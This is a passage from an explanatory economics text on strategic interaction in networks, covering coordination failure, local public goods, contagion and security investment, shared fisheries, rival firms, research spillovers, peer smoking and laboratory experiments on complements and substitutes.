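Occasional mistakes can move a group from one equilibrium to another, but not necessarily to the better one. Jackson and Zenou describe a yes-or-no game in which two neighbours who both act gain b each, while someone who acts when her neighbour doesn't loses c. Everyone acting is always the best equilibrium. Suppose everyone is linked to everyone else and people occasionally choose wrongly. If c is clearly larger than b, a large group spends almost all its time with nobody acting as mistakes become rarer, because it takes fewer mistakes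 to destroy the good equilibrium than to reach it. In a star, of which the line is the smallest example, one person is linked to all the others, who have no other links, and a single mistake by that person can tip everyone either way.

Part of a network can also be stuck while the rest isn't. Jackson and Zenou report Stephen Morris's condition that some people can act while others don't if the members of each group have enough of their links with one another. Suppose two triangles are joined by one link, and people act if at least half of their neighbours do. One triangle can act while the other doesn't, because the linking person in the active triangle has two active neighbours out of three, and her counterpart in the other has only one out of three. This can't happen in the line, because each end has only the centre to follow.

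Coordination failure is a different problem from the gap between equilibrium and optimum. In the S-shaped example, moving from 0 to the best equilibrium raises welfare from 0 to 24 and requires only a change in what people expect of each other. Moving from there to the optimum, which is about 5.93 in the centre and 5.15 at each end, adds another 3.9, bringing welfare to 27.9. Staying there requires a lasting change in incentives, because if the others were at the optimum, the centre would prefer 4.34 and each end 4.49.

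Both problems appear in *Coordination Failures and Stackelberg Leadership in Housing Development with Network Effects* (2026), a model in which more housing makes housing more valuable. It has a low and a high equilibrium, and a large developer who builds first can move the market to the high one. That solves the coordination failure, but housing remains below the optimal level. When network effects are strong, the developer builds beyond the high equilibrium because she considers how each home raises the value of her others. This closes only part of the remaining gap, since she ignores the benefit to everyone else.

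People may also fail to reach any equilibrium because they guess wrongly about each other. Kets, Kager and Sandroni (2021), in *The Value of a Coordination Game*, model how people reason about what others will do, and find that making the worse equilibrium more attractive can leave everyone worse off. If two people know that one option is far better, they both choose it. If the other option improves until it is nearly as good, they may choose differently and both lose. For the same reason, a subsidy for investment can lower welfare even if it makes people more likely to invest. These results depend on the paper's theory of how people reason, since the equilibria don't change when the worse option improves.

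With negative externalities, people can be stuck doing too much. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on TikTok and Instagram with college students, whose answers had real consequences. By the usual measure, which takes other people's use as given, the platforms made students better off. Once the researchers included the harm to people who stay off a platform while others use it, the effect on welfare was negative, and even active users preferred the platform not to exist. We would expect this if other people's use both hurts a student and gives her more reason to join. A platform is of little use to someone who is alone on it, so there is probably also an equilibrium in which nobody uses it, but a student can't bring that about by deleting only her own account.

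## Substitutes with positive externalities: free riding, and people who do too much

When actions are complements, everyone errs in the same direction, but with substitutes some people may do too little while others do too much. If externalities are positive and the equilibrium isn't optimal, at least one person does less than she would at the social optimum. Her neighbours may do too much to make up for this, and together they can push the total above its optimal level. Welfare in this section is the sum of the payoffs of everyone in the network.

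### Local public goods

A local public good is something that one person pays for and her neighbours also use, such as a ladder that the whole street borrows or a farmer's trial of a new seed. In *Games Played on Networks* (2015), Bramoullé and Kranton describe a model of such goods that they first studied in 2007. Each person benefits from everything she and her neighbours provide but pays only for what she provides herself. Each further unit is worth less to her than the one before.

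In the line, let s_i be the total that person i and her neighbours provide, and suppose her payoff is:

u_i = 2s_i − ½s_i² − a_i

One more unit is worth 2 − s_i to her and costs her 1, so she wants s_i to be 1. If her neighbours provide less than that, she makes up the difference. If they provide 1 or more, she free rides, providing nothing herself. The actions are substitutes because a neighbour's unit replaces one of her own, and the externality is positive as long as s_i is below 2.

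This game has two equilibria. Either the centre provides 1 and both ends free ride on her, or each end provides 1 and the centre free rides on them.

| | Centre | Each end | Total | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equilibrium: centre provides** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3.5 |
| **Equilibrium: ends provide** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Social optimum** | 1.67 | 0 | 1.67 | 4.17 |

At the optimum the centre provides everything, because a unit from her serves three people while a unit from an end serves only two. She should provide 1.67 units, the point at which the value of one more unit to all three people combined has fallen to its cost of 1. A unit from an end would then be worth only 0.67 to the two people it serves, which is less than it costs.

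When the ends provide, the centre therefore does too little, the ends do too much, and the total is too high. The centre does not want to correct this, because her payoff is 2 when the ends provide and only 0.28 at the optimum. Even when she provides 1 herself, her payoff is 0.5, so she would agree to the optimum only if the others paid her.

The equilibrium in which the centre provides everything has higher welfare, but it is also more fragile. Suppose the centre provides 1, then cuts back to 0.99. Each end makes up the missing 0.01, so the centre now has 1.01 and cuts back to 0.98. The ends then provide 0.02 each, and this continues until they provide everything. In the other equilibrium, each end provides 1. If one end cuts back slightly, the centre still has almost 2 and does nothing, so that end soon returns to 1.

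### When neighbours benefit only partly

Someone may benefit less from a neighbour's unit than from her own. Let δ be the fraction of a neighbour's unit that reaches her, so that s_i = a_i + δ × (sum of the neighbours' actions). Her best reply is 1 − δ × (sum of the neighbours' actions), or zero if that is negative, which is the standard best reply with φ = −δ. Multiplying out the payoff gives the standard payoff with the same φ, plus a term that depends only on the neighbours' actions. This term is a pure externality, and it is large enough to make the whole externality positive.

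| δ | Equilibrium (centre, ends) | Optimum (centre, ends) | Total in equilibrium | Total at optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.57, 0.86 | 0.98, 0.90 | 2.29 | 2.78 |
| 0.4 | 0.29, 0.88 | 1.19, 0.64 | 2.06 | 2.47 |
| 0.9 | 0, 1 | 1.76, 0 | 2 | 1.76 |

When δ is 0.25, all three people do too little. At 0.4, the ends do too much but the total is still too low. Above 0.5, the centre does nothing in equilibrium and the total is too high. When δ is below 1, no equilibrium has only the centre providing, because the ends want to top up what reaches them, which starts the same unravelling as before.

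At δ = 0.9, welfare rises if the person at one end does slightly more, as expected with a positive externality, even though she would do nothing at the optimum. If she does 0.1 more, she loses 0.005 and the centre gains 0.014. The small change leaves the centre doing nothing, whereas at the optimum the centre makes the effort.

Bramoullé and Kranton also describe a yes-or-no version, the "best-shot" game, in which a person gains 1 if she or any neighbour acts, and acting costs her something between 0 and 1. Suppose ten households live next to an eleventh but not next to each other. In one equilibrium the eleventh household buys a ladder and the others borrow it, but it is also an equilibrium for each of the ten to buy a ladder while the eleventh borrows. Each of the ten then needs its own ladder because its only neighbour doesn't have one.

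*Strategic Interaction and Networks* (Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours, 2014) reports that in larger networks with δ = 1, the stable equilibria are all-or-nothing. No two providers are neighbours, and everyone else has a provider as a neighbour. The paper also cites field evidence of free riding on information. Oil companies drilled fewer exploratory wells when they could learn from other firms' wells, and some Indian farmers left it to others to try new Green Revolution seeds.

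### Why the lowest eigenvalue matters

With complements, the largest eigenvalue of the network determines whether feedback stays within bounds. Bramoullé and colleagues show that with substitutes the key number is the lowest eigenvalue, which is negative. The eigenvalues of the line are 1.41, 0 and −1.41.

Each eigenvalue has a pattern of changes that keeps its proportions as people respond to their neighbours. For the lowest eigenvalue of the line, each end does 1 more and the centre does 1.41 less. Each end then wants to do 1.41δ more, because her only neighbour has cut back by 1.41. The centre wants to do 2δ less, because her neighbours have added 2 between them. Since 2δ is 1.41 times 1.41δ, every response is 1.41δ times the original change. If δ is above 0.71, the responses are larger than the changes that caused them, and the gap between the centre and the ends keeps growing until someone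 reaches zero.

The largest eigenvalue corresponds to a pattern in which everyone moves in the same direction. With substitutes, if everyone does more, everyone then wants to do less, so such a change dies out if people adjust gradually.

A function shows how this affects the number of equilibria. It is the sum of a_i − ½a_i² over everyone, minus δa_ia_j for each link. Its slope in person i's action is 1 − a_i − δ × (sum of her neighbours' actions), which is positive exactly when she wants to do more. Game theorists call such a function a potential. If it is dome-shaped, only its highest point can be an equilibrium. It is dome-shaped when δ times the absolute value of the lowest eigenvalue is below 1.

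In a line of four people, the lowest eigenvalue is −1.62, so there is only one equilibrium as long as δ is below 0.62. Bramoullé and colleagues find that two more appear once δ passes that value. At δ = 0.8, one equilibrium has the two people at the ends doing 0.86 each and the two in the middle doing 0.17 each. In another, the person at one end does 1, her neighbour does nothing and the other two do 0.56 each. The third is the mirror image of the second. Identical people in matching positions can therefore do very different amounts. In other networks, the equilibrium can remain unique beyond the limit set by the lowest eigenvalue. A line of three has only one equilibrium for every δ below 1, because the amount the person in the centre does reaches zero at δ = 0.5 and can't go lower.

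Feedback between substitutes is strongest when people fall into two groups with links only between the groups, as in the line. If one group does more, the other does less, which gives the first group a reason to do still more. Linking the two ends of the line, persons 1 and 3, turns it into a triangle. When person 1 does more, persons 2 and 3 both have a reason to do less, but person 3's cut gives person 2 a reason to do more. These effects partly cancel out, and the lowest eigenvalue moves from −1.41 to −1. The largest eigenvalue rises from 1.41 to 2, so the new link strengthens feedback between complements but weakens it between substitutes.

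In the triangle with δ = 0.9, everyone provides 0.36 in equilibrium, but the optimum is 0.59 each. The extra link puts all three people in the same position, and they all now do too little.

Bramoullé and colleagues apply the result to firms that learn from each other's research. If firms have links mainly to others nearby, there can be clusters in which every firm does some research. If they also have many links to distant firms, the lowest eigenvalue is further from zero, and in every stable equilibrium only a few firms do research.

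### Four shots or three

In 1963, before the work on externalities in networks, James Buchanan and Milton Kafoglis challenged the standard view, which goes back to Arthur Pigou, that markets provide too little of anything that benefits bystanders. They wanted to explain why spending on medical care had grown faster in the United States than in Britain, which had a national health service. If markets neglect benefits to others, one might expect spending to have grown faster in Britain.

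Olson and Zeckhauser (1967) use immunisation examples in *Collective Goods, Comparative Advantage, and Alliance Efficiency*. In the simplest, B's shots protect both B and A, while A's shots protect only A. A wants three shots' worth of protection. B is willing to pay for one shot and would benefit slightly from a second. If each decides separately, B buys one and A buys two. It would be more efficient for B to buy two and A one, because B's second shot would save A the cost of a shot and also give B some benefit. The market therefore provides the right total of three shots but distributes them inefficiently.

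In another example, shots for either A or B protect both. Each buys two in equilibrium, but at the optimum B gets three and A gets none, so the total is too high even though the shots have positive externalities. Buchanan and Kafoglis found that the amount of immunity, not only the number of shots, could be higher in equilibrium than at the optimum, and they suggested that people were consuming too much of it.

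Olson and Zeckhauser (1970), in *The Efficient Production of External Economies*, replied that the wrong people were getting the shots. B produces immunity more efficiently than A, so an ideal arrangement can produce more immunity with the same number of shots, or even fewer. Likewise, when the ends of the line provide and δ = 1, the three people enjoy totals of 1, 2 and 1, which add up to 4. At the optimum, their totals add up to 5, although they provide less.

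This doesn't explain how immunity itself can be higher in equilibrium. Olson and Zeckhauser explain that by distinguishing the total cost from the cost of one more unit. Giving B three shots is the best way to protect the pair, but a fourth for B would add almost nothing. If A and B split the three shots, a fourth would still add a lot. An inefficient way of providing immunity can therefore make it worthwhile to provide more.

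They also deny that the equilibrium amount is excessive. If the same people kept providing the good in the same inefficient way, an increase could make everyone better off. In the line with δ = 0.9, if only the ends may provide, welfare is highest when each provides 1.07 instead of 1, which raises it from 2.98 to 2.99. If the centre takes over, welfare rises to 4.04. Providing more therefore helps a little, but almost all of the loss comes from the wrong people providing the good. When δ is 1, more from the ends doesn't help at all, because the centre already has as much as she can use.

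Buchanan and Kafoglis were right that positive externalities don't guarantee too small a total, since one counterexample is enough to establish that. But the case for intervention is no weaker, because the market then fails in two ways instead of one, as Olson and Zeckhauser point out. They add that governments may do even worse. Olson and Zeckhauser's claim that the amount isn't excessive holds only if the same people keep providing it. A planner who could choose the providers would want a smaller total. Spending figures alone, such as those for American and British medicine, therefore can't show whether a country provides too much or too little.

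### Protection against contagion

Computer security resembles immunisation because a protected machine doesn't pass on a virus. In *Network security and contagion*, Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar (2016) model people who each choose a probability q_i of being immune, at a cost that rises faster as q_i increases. A virus then strikes one person at random and spreads along links, stopping at anyone who is immune. Each person's payoff is her probability of staying uninfected minus her cost.

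Given what everyone else invests, a person always invests less than would be best for the group, because she ignores the benefit to the people she protects. But her underinvestment makes the virus more likely to reach others, who may respond by investing more than they would at the group's optimum.

This happens in the line if security costs ½q². Each person then invests an amount equal to the probability that the virus reaches her, which in equilibrium is 0.67 for the centre and 0.5 for each end. At the optimum, the centre makes herself completely immune, so the virus can't cross from one end to the other. Each end can then be infected only by a direct hit, which has a probability of one third, so she invests 0.33. The ends overinvest in equilibrium. Total investment is 1.67 in both cases, but the expected number of infections is 0.72 in equilibrium and 0.44 at the optimum.

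Acemoglu and colleagues identify two cases in which nobody overinvests. The first is an equilibrium in which everyone invests the same amount, in a network where all positions are alike and everyone has the same costs. In the second, costs rise so steeply that everyone invests little. People then have little effect on each other's risk, so one person's underinvestment gives the others little reason to invest more. If security in the line costs five times as much, the centre invests 0.18 and each end 0.17, while the optimum is 0.36 for the centre and 0.22 for each end.

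A person's equilibrium investment depends on how well others shield her, whereas her socially optimal investment depends on how many pairs of people she stands between. The person at the centre of the line is both the least shielded and the best placed to shield others. In larger networks these can be different people, so the person who invests most in equilibrium may not be the one who should.

An earlier version, *Network Security and Contagion* by Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar (2013), makes the stronger claim that there can be fewer infections in equilibrium than at the optimum. Its example is a star of five people in which the centre invests 0.2 and the other four invest 1 each. But this isn't an equilibrium, because any of the outer four would gain by cutting her investment to about 0.45. The published version leaves the example out. The earlier version also proves that in networks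 without loops, there are at least as many infections in equilibrium as at the optimum if costs rise steeply enough. Some people could still overinvest in that case, because the result is only about the number of infections.

### When an attacker picks the target

So far the virus has struck at random, but Acemoglu and colleagues also consider an attacker who sees how much everyone has invested and aims to infect as many people as possible. A person who invests more still blocks the spread, but she also makes the attacker more likely to choose someone else, much as a burglar alarm may send a burglar next door. This second effect is a negative externality. It also makes investments partly complementary, because when her neighbour invests, she becomes a more likely target and has more reason to invest herself.

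In their example with two linked people, each invests 0.66 in equilibrium, while the optimum is 0.63. Solving it with their stated costs gives an equilibrium of about 0.71, so the overinvestment is somewhat larger than they report. Both people overinvest because the harm from diverting the attack outweighs the benefit from blocking it.

If aiming is hard for the attacker, he strikes almost at random and people underinvest as before, but if it is easy, they overinvest. Acemoglu and colleagues prove both results for networks in which any two people could swap places without changing the network.

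If aiming costs the attacker nothing, there may be no equilibrium in which people choose definite amounts. Suppose two people are not linked and the attacker always picks the less secure one. If they invest equally, each wants to invest slightly more than the other. If one invests more, she can save money by cutting back a little and still not be the target.

### Whether vaccination is a substitute

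Buchanan and Kafoglis assumed that a person buys fewer shots when someone else's shots protect her. This is right as far as the risk of infection goes. Suppose a disease strikes one of the three people in the line at random and spreads to everyone it can reach. If nobody is vaccinated, a person at either end is certain to catch it. If the person in the centre is vaccinated, the end person's risk falls to one third, so a vaccine is worth only a third as much to her.

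But people may also copy each other, as the survey of Americans and the experiment with British adults suggested. In both, the effect levelled off at high coverage. This doesn't prove that free riding outweighs copying there, since the urge to copy may simply have stopped growing. People who state an intention may also act differently when they have to make an appointment.

Even a weak tendency to copy neighbours may make vaccination a complement. Suppose the disease has a one in ten chance of reaching the line. If the person at the centre gets vaccinated, the risk to the person at the end falls from 10% to 3.3%, which reduces the value of her own vaccine by about 7% of the harm from falling ill. If reassurance or a wish to fit in makes the vaccine more attractive to her by more than that, her neighbour's vaccination makes her keener to get vaccinated. Free riding should therefore matter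 most for diseases that are likely to arrive and serious enough for people to follow the risk closely.

Whether vaccinations are complements or substitutes affects who is likely to make a mistake. If they are complements, everyone who gets vaccinated would also do so at the optimum, and news of high uptake encourages more people to get vaccinated. If they are substitutes, the same news may discourage people, and those at the edge of a network may get vaccinated when they wouldn't at the optimum, because someone with many contacts hasn't.

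Friends tend to share doctors, habits and beliefs, so they may make similar choices even if they don't influence each other. A better test would be to offer the vaccine free to a random group and record how many of their friends then get it. Repeating the test with the tetanus vaccine would help to separate the two forces. Tetanus doesn't spread from person to person, so a friend's shot offers no protection to free ride on, and any response must come from copying or from what people learn from each other.

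## Substitutes with negative externalities: shared resources and rival firms

Fishing a shared stock is a game of substitutes with a negative externality. The boats usually fish too much in total, though some may fish too little. Rival firms face similar incentives, but their customers benefit when the firms produce more, so whether they produce too much or too little can depend on whether customers are counted. Welfare in this section is the sum of the payoffs of the boats, firms or people in the network, except where buyers are added.

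### Why restraint doesn't pay

Suppose three boats fish the same stock, and each day a boat spends at sea earns 12 minus the total number of days that all three fish. If two boats go out for 3 days each, the third boat's best reply is also 3 days. In equilibrium the boats fish for 9 days in total, each day earns 3, and the fleet earns 27. If they fished for only 6 days in total, each day would earn 6 and the fleet would earn 36.

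One crew can't achieve much of this alone. If it cuts back from 3 days to 2, the others each go up to 3.33, which offsets two thirds of the cut, so the total falls only to 8.67. The crew that cut back now earns 6.7 instead of 9, while the others earn 11.1 each.

The problem gets worse with more boats. Eleven boats would each go out for one day and earn 11 in total, although they could earn 36 from the same stock by fishing less. As the number of boats grows, the fleet's total earnings approach zero.

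### Shrimp and whales

In a real fishery, timing also matters, because animals left in the water can grow or breed. But a crew gains from leaving a shrimp to grow only if nobody else catches it first. Huang and Smith (2014), in *The dynamic efficiency costs of common-pool resource exploitation*, studied this problem in the North Carolina shrimp fishery, using six years of records on every vessel's trips, catches and prices, along with weather and fuel costs. They estimated what a trip was worth from the fishermen's choices about when to go out, then compared actual fishing with the best schedule for the fleet.

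The boats fished too much early in the season. An earlier version of the study, in Huang's dissertation, *Three Essays on Analyses of Marine Resources Management with Micro-data* (2009), estimated the loss at 17.4% of the fishery's annual revenue. When the final version came out, Smith told Duke Today (2014) that better management could in some cases raise revenue by 20%, and that profits could rise by up to 49% on average under perfect conditions. The estimates measure the cost of fishermen responding to each other as they would in equilibrium, but they assume this behaviour rather than test for it.

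Huang and Smith also found that crowding offsets part of the loss from fishing too early. Crowding lowers catches on the day, which keeps some boats at home, and the shrimp they would have caught grow larger and sell for more later in the season.

The American whaling industry was unregulated and offers a longer record. Yun (2025), in *Navigating the Commons*, followed 1,060 whaling firms between 1804 and 1909. The average vessel caught about 25 whales a year in the 1820s but 12 in the 1850s. In 1838 one logbook keeper wrote, "O dear whare are all the whales gone to". Revenue per vessel still rose because whale products became more expensive, so firms continued to have reason to hunt.

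Yun separates two ways in which whalers harmed each other, by depleting the whale population and by crowding. He estimates that the 14% fall in the population between 1820 and 1850 cut a firm's catch by 54%, and that crowding by other vessels cut it by another 11%. The first estimate is surprisingly large for such a modest decline. Yun projected the population from catch records and a biological model, so it may also reflect other changes that made whales harder to find, such as whales leaving the known hunting grounds.

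He then estimated how the industry would have developed under the best set of taxes. Over the whole period, in millions of 1880 dollars, the results are:

| | No regulation | Best taxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Whaling firms** | −7.6 | 37.9 |
| **Buyers of whale products** | 42.8 | 28.3 |
| **Government revenue** | 0 | 56.2 |
| **Total** | 35.2 | 122.3 |

Even after paying the taxes, the firms do better than without regulation, because fewer of them waste money on ships. Buyers lose because less oil and whalebone reaches the market, but their loss is much smaller than the other gains, so whaling was excessive even after counting the buyers' loss.

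### When the ends do too little

In these examples everyone uses the same stock. In the line, the centre's fishing ground overlaps with those of both ends, but the ends don't compete with each other. With the standard payoff and φ at −0.25, the equilibrium equations are centre = 1 − 0.5 × end and end = 1 − 0.25 × centre. Solving them gives 0.57 for the centre and 0.86 for each end.

At the optimum, the centre does nothing and each end does 1. In equilibrium, the total is too high, at 2.29 instead of 2, but the ends do too little. A unit by the centre harms two boats, while a unit by an end harms only one, so it is better for the centre to stop. The ends then harm nobody and should do as much as they would alone.

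Welfare rises from 0.90 to 1. Each end's payoff rises from 0.37 to 0.5, and the centre's falls from 0.16 to 0. Together, the ends gain enough to pay the centre to stay in port. Without a payment or a tax, the centre wouldn't stay there, because its best reply is 0.5 when each end does 1.

As in the local public good, the effects of small changes are a poor guide to how much the ends should fish at the optimum. At the equilibrium, a slight cut by one end would raise welfare because the centre is fishing and would benefit.

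| φ | Equilibrium (centre, ends) | Optimum (centre, ends) | Total in equilibrium | Total at optimum | Welfare at equilibrium | Welfare at optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.82, 0.92 | 0.65, 0.87 | 2.65 | 2.39 | 1.18 | 1.20 |
| −0.25 | 0.57, 0.86 | 0, 1 | 2.29 | 2 | 0.90 | 1 |
| −0.4 | 0.29, 0.88 | 0, 1 | 2.06 | 2 | 0.82 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

When the harm is weak, all three do too much. The ends start to do too little once φ falls below about −0.19. At −0.5 the problem disappears, because competition from the ends is strong enough to keep the centre in port without intervention. So stronger harm between neighbours doesn't always mean a larger loss.

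The local public good game with δ at 0.25 has the same best replies and equilibrium, but in that game all three people do too little. Someone who knew only how people respond to each other would predict behaviour correctly in both games, but couldn't tell whether there was too much or too little of it.

### Rival firms and their customers

Bramoullé and colleagues give a third game with the same best replies, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price depends on their output. Economists call this Cournot competition. Suppose the centre's product is a substitute for both of the others, and that each firm's price exceeds its unit cost by:

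1 − ½ × (own output) − 0.25 × (sum of the neighbours' outputs)

Multiplying this by the firm's own output gives the standard payoff with φ = −0.25, so the equilibrium is again 0.57 and 0.86. The optimal outputs of 0 and 1 now maximise the firms' joint profit, so a cartel would choose them.

Buyers gain from lower prices. Their surplus is the difference between what they would be willing to pay and what they do pay. If we add it to profit, the optimum changes:

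| | Centre, ends | Total output | Profit | Buyers' surplus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Highest joint profit** | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| **Equilibrium** | 0.57, 0.86 | 2.29 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 1.59 |
| **Best with buyers included** | 0, 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Total output is too high for the firms but too low once buyers are included. When a firm produces more, its rivals' prices fall, and the rivals' customers gain exactly what the rivals lose. The firm's own customers also pay less, so the net externality on everyone else is positive. In the fishery, by contrast, nobody gains when a crew has to search longer for fish, so the lost catches are a net loss.

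The centre firm produces too much, whether or not buyers' welfare is counted. Buyers gain little from its product when they can get plenty of the other two, so the end firms should serve the whole market even when buyers are included. Total output alone does not show that the centre produces too much.

In practice, a large part of the loss from weak competition may come from firms producing the wrong mix of goods. *Product Differentiation and Oligopoly* (Pellegrino, 2023) models American listed companies as a network, using their product descriptions to estimate how closely they compete. In the model, total surplus would rise by 12.6 percentage points if all firms priced at cost, and about 7.7 of those points would come from a better mix of goods rather than higher total output. If a single owner ran every firm to maximise joint profit, total surplus would fall by about a tenth and buyers'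 surplus by about 38%.

The same large investors hold shares in many competing firms, so a milder version of that single owner may already exist. Ederer and Pellegrino (2025), in *A Tale of Two Networks*, estimate that if firms had taken their shareholders' stakes in rivals into account in 2021, annual profits would have risen from $2.17 trillion to $3.30 trillion, but buyers' surplus would have fallen from $7.40 trillion to $5.00 trillion. The firms would have corrected an externality among themselves but made the overall outcome worse. The estimate assumes that managers act this way, and studies of whether they do have had mixed results.

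Crime raises the same question of who is counted, with victims in place of buyers.

### Research that helps and hurts rivals

A firm's research can help its rivals, who learn from it, and also hurt them by taking their customers. In a textbook model, two identical firms sell the same product, and each extra unit sold lowers the price by 1. Research that cuts one firm's unit cost by 1 also cuts the other's by β, the share of the knowledge that leaks out. After both firms adjust their output, the rival's output changes by (2β − 1)/3.

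The rival's output falls by 0.2 if β is 0.2 and rises by 0.2 if β is 0.8, and its profit moves in the same direction. The externality between the firms changes sign when β is one half. The cross-derivative changes sign there too, because a firm that sells more gains more from cutting its costs. Research is therefore a substitute with a negative externality when less than half of the knowledge leaks out, and a complement with a positive externality when more than half does.

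Buyers gain in both cases because total output rises and the price falls. If each firm sells q, the combined effect on the rival and the buyers is 2βq. The rival's loss cancels the buyers' gain when there are no leaks, but with any leak, a little more research by either firm would benefit the firms and buyers as a group, even when it hurts the rival.

The size of these effects is hard to measure because firms with similar technology often sell similar products. In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013), Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen measured the two kinds of similarity separately for American firms. They found that the knowledge effect was larger, and that the return to society from research was at least twice the return to the firm that paid for it.

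With more than two firms, the ones that share knowledge may not be the ones that compete. *R&D Networks*, by König, Liu and Zenou (2019), models firms that have research partners and also compete with others in their market. For a simple version on the line, suppose the links are research partnerships with φ at 0.25, but all three firms compete for the same customers. This competition lowers each firm's payoff by 0.2 × (own action) for every unit that any other firm does. Partners still benefit each other slightly, while the two end firms, which aren't partners, only harm each other.

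In equilibrium, the centre firm's research level is 1.09 and each end firm's is 0.88. Joint profit is highest when the centre does 1.16 and each end does 0.80. The centre does too little because both of the other firms benefit from its research. The ends do too much because the harm each does to the other outweighs the small benefit to the centre. A single subsidy or tax on all research would therefore move at least one firm in the wrong direction.

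Firms may also consider competition when choosing their partners. In Hiller's (2020) *A Simple Model of Network Formation with Congestion Effects*, people choose both their links and their effort. Neighbours' efforts are complements, but everyone competes. If the complementarity is stronger than the competition, the networks that form are nested, meaning that anyone linked to a poorly connected person is also linked to the better connected ones.

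### Friends who smoke

Competition can also be local. In *Games on Networks: Direct Complements and Indirect Substitutes* (Currarini, Fumagalli and Panebianco, 2012), people are keener to smoke when their friends do, but they also worry about how much smoke their friends breathe. Each extra cigarette worries them more if the friend already breathes a lot of smoke. The smoking levels of two people who share a friend but aren't friends themselves are therefore substitutes, so if one smokes more, the other has more reason to smoke less.

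In the line, this applies to the two ends, who both expose the centre to their smoke. The example uses the standard payoff with φ at 0.25 and subtracts, for each of a person's friends, a tenth of the square of the smoke that friend breathes, including the friend's own. It leaves out people's worry about their own health to isolate the effect. The centre then smokes 0.77 and each end 0.74, compared with 1.71 and 1.43 if people don't worry about their friends' health either. Everyone still smokes too much, since the optimum is 0.50 for the centre and 0.47 for each end.

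When people worry about their friends' exposure to smoke, the person in the middle of a short line smokes barely more than those at the ends, and in a longer line she smokes less. In a line of five, the person in the middle smokes 1.92 and those at the ends 1.46 if nobody worries about friends, but 0.54 and 0.77 if they do. She smokes less than those at the ends because she has more friends of friends, so more people are already exposing her friends to smoke. If everyone competed with everyone else instead, the most central people would still do the most.

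More friendships can also raise or lower smoking. If everyone has d friends, each person has d people to copy, but the worry operates along d² two-step paths. With a worry one tenth as strong as before, each person smokes 1.61 if everyone has two friends, 2.94 with six and 0.89 with twelve.

Currarini and colleagues note that their model fits evidence that heavy smokers have moved to the edges of social networks. But this could also have happened because people stopped being friends with smokers. *Peer effects and local congestion in networks* (2017), the published version of their paper, uses data from a Dutch secondary school to support the assumption that friends of friends compete. If they do, studies of direct friends alone will underestimate how much people copy each other, because concern for friends partly hides the copying.

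## Laboratory tests of the four combinations

In laboratory experiments, most groups end up near the equilibrium or between it and the social optimum, but some move past the equilibrium, away from the optimum. The experimenter sets the payoffs and so knows the equilibrium and the optimum exactly, which is rarely possible for activities outside the laboratory, such as studying or fishing. In this section, welfare means the sum of the participants' payoffs.

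### Four games with the same equilibrium

In early experiments on competing firms, people who chose prices tended to settle above the equilibrium, which raised their joint profits, while people who chose quantities tended to produce more than in equilibrium, which lowered them. Prices are complements with a positive externality and quantities are substitutes with a negative one, so the difference could have come from either the type of strategic interaction or the sign of the externality.

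In *Cooperation in Experimental Games of Strategic Complements and Substitutes*, Potters and Suetens (2009) varied the two properties separately. At Tilburg University, 110 students formed 55 pairs and kept the same partner for 30 paid rounds. Each round, both partners chose a number from 0 to 28. They had a payoff table and a calculator, and the instructions didn't mention firms or prices.

Each pair played one of four games, one for each combination. In every game, the equilibrium was for both partners to choose 14, which earned them 27.7 points each, while the joint optimum earned them 41.9 each. When one partner chose one unit more, the other's best reply rose by 0.3 with complements and fell by 0.3 with substitutes. The last column of the table shows how far pairs moved from the equilibrium (0) towards the joint optimum (1), averaged over all rounds.

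| | Equilibrium | Joint optimum | Average choice | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Complements, positive externality** | 14 | 25.5 | 18.8 | 0.42 |
| **Complements, negative externality** | 14 | 2.5 | 8.4 | 0.49 |
| **Substitutes, positive externality** | 14 | 25.5 | 16.0 | 0.17 |
| **Substitutes, negative externality** | 14 | 2.5 | 11.2 | 0.24 |

Pairs averaged 0.45 with complements and 0.20 with substitutes. The difference was small and not statistically significant in the first round, so the overall difference seems to have come mainly from how partners responded to each other.

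Suppose the externality is positive and one partner chooses 25.5, hoping that the other will follow. A self-interested partner raises her choice to 17.4 with complements but lowers it to 10.6 with substitutes. The pair's average is then about 0.65 of the way to the optimum with complements and 0.35 with substitutes, although in both cases one partner cooperates fully and the other acts in her own interest.

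The students were more cooperative than this. When one partner changed her choice by 1, the other moved in the same direction in the next round, by an average of 0.31 with complements and 0.14 with substitutes. With substitutes, a self-interested student would have moved 0.3 in the opposite direction. Potters and Suetens attribute this to people who return cooperation for cooperation. Substitutes weaken that tendency but don't necessarily reverse it.

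In 11 pairs with complements and 11 with substitutes, both partners reached the joint optimum and stayed there almost to the end. Reaching it took 7 rounds on average with complements and 14 with substitutes. Most of the overall difference between complements and substitutes came from the other 33 pairs, who averaged 0.20 with complements and −0.08 with substitutes, slightly worse than equilibrium. In the last round, when choices could no longer affect later rounds, the averages across all pairs fell to 0.12 with complements and −0.26 with substitutes.

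Complements don't always have this advantage. Mermer, Müller and Suetens (2021), in *Cooperation in infinitely repeated games of strategic complements and substitutes*, ran similar games without a known last round and found that first-round choices were more cooperative with substitutes. They attribute this to risk. In the 2009 games, a player who chose the joint optimum while her partner played a best reply earned about 6 points with complements and 11 with substitutes. As the rounds went on, partners followed cooperative moves more readily with complements, which offset the first-round difference.

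### When a higher number helps or harms

In all four of the 2009 games, the average choice was between the equilibrium and the optimum. People did too little when the externality was positive and too much when it was negative, as the rule for small changes predicts. The sign of the externality made no significant difference to how far they moved from the equilibrium towards the optimum.

However, Potters and Suetens changed the sign of the externality by measuring the action backwards, so that choosing 10 in one version had the same consequences as choosing 18 in the other. The experiment therefore tested framing, by checking whether people cooperate less when a higher number harms their partner than when it helps. With only 13 or 14 pairs per game, and large differences between pairs, it could easily have missed a difference of 0.2.

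Other researchers have found framing effects. Potters and Suetens cite five studies, including Andreoni (1995) and a meta-analysis by Zelmer (2003), that found more cooperation with positive externalities. They also cite one by Brewer and Kramer (1986) that found the opposite. The results may differ because the Tilburg students all read the same neutral instructions and had to work out from a table whether a higher number helped or harmed others. Wording that stresses the help or the harm might have a stronger effect.

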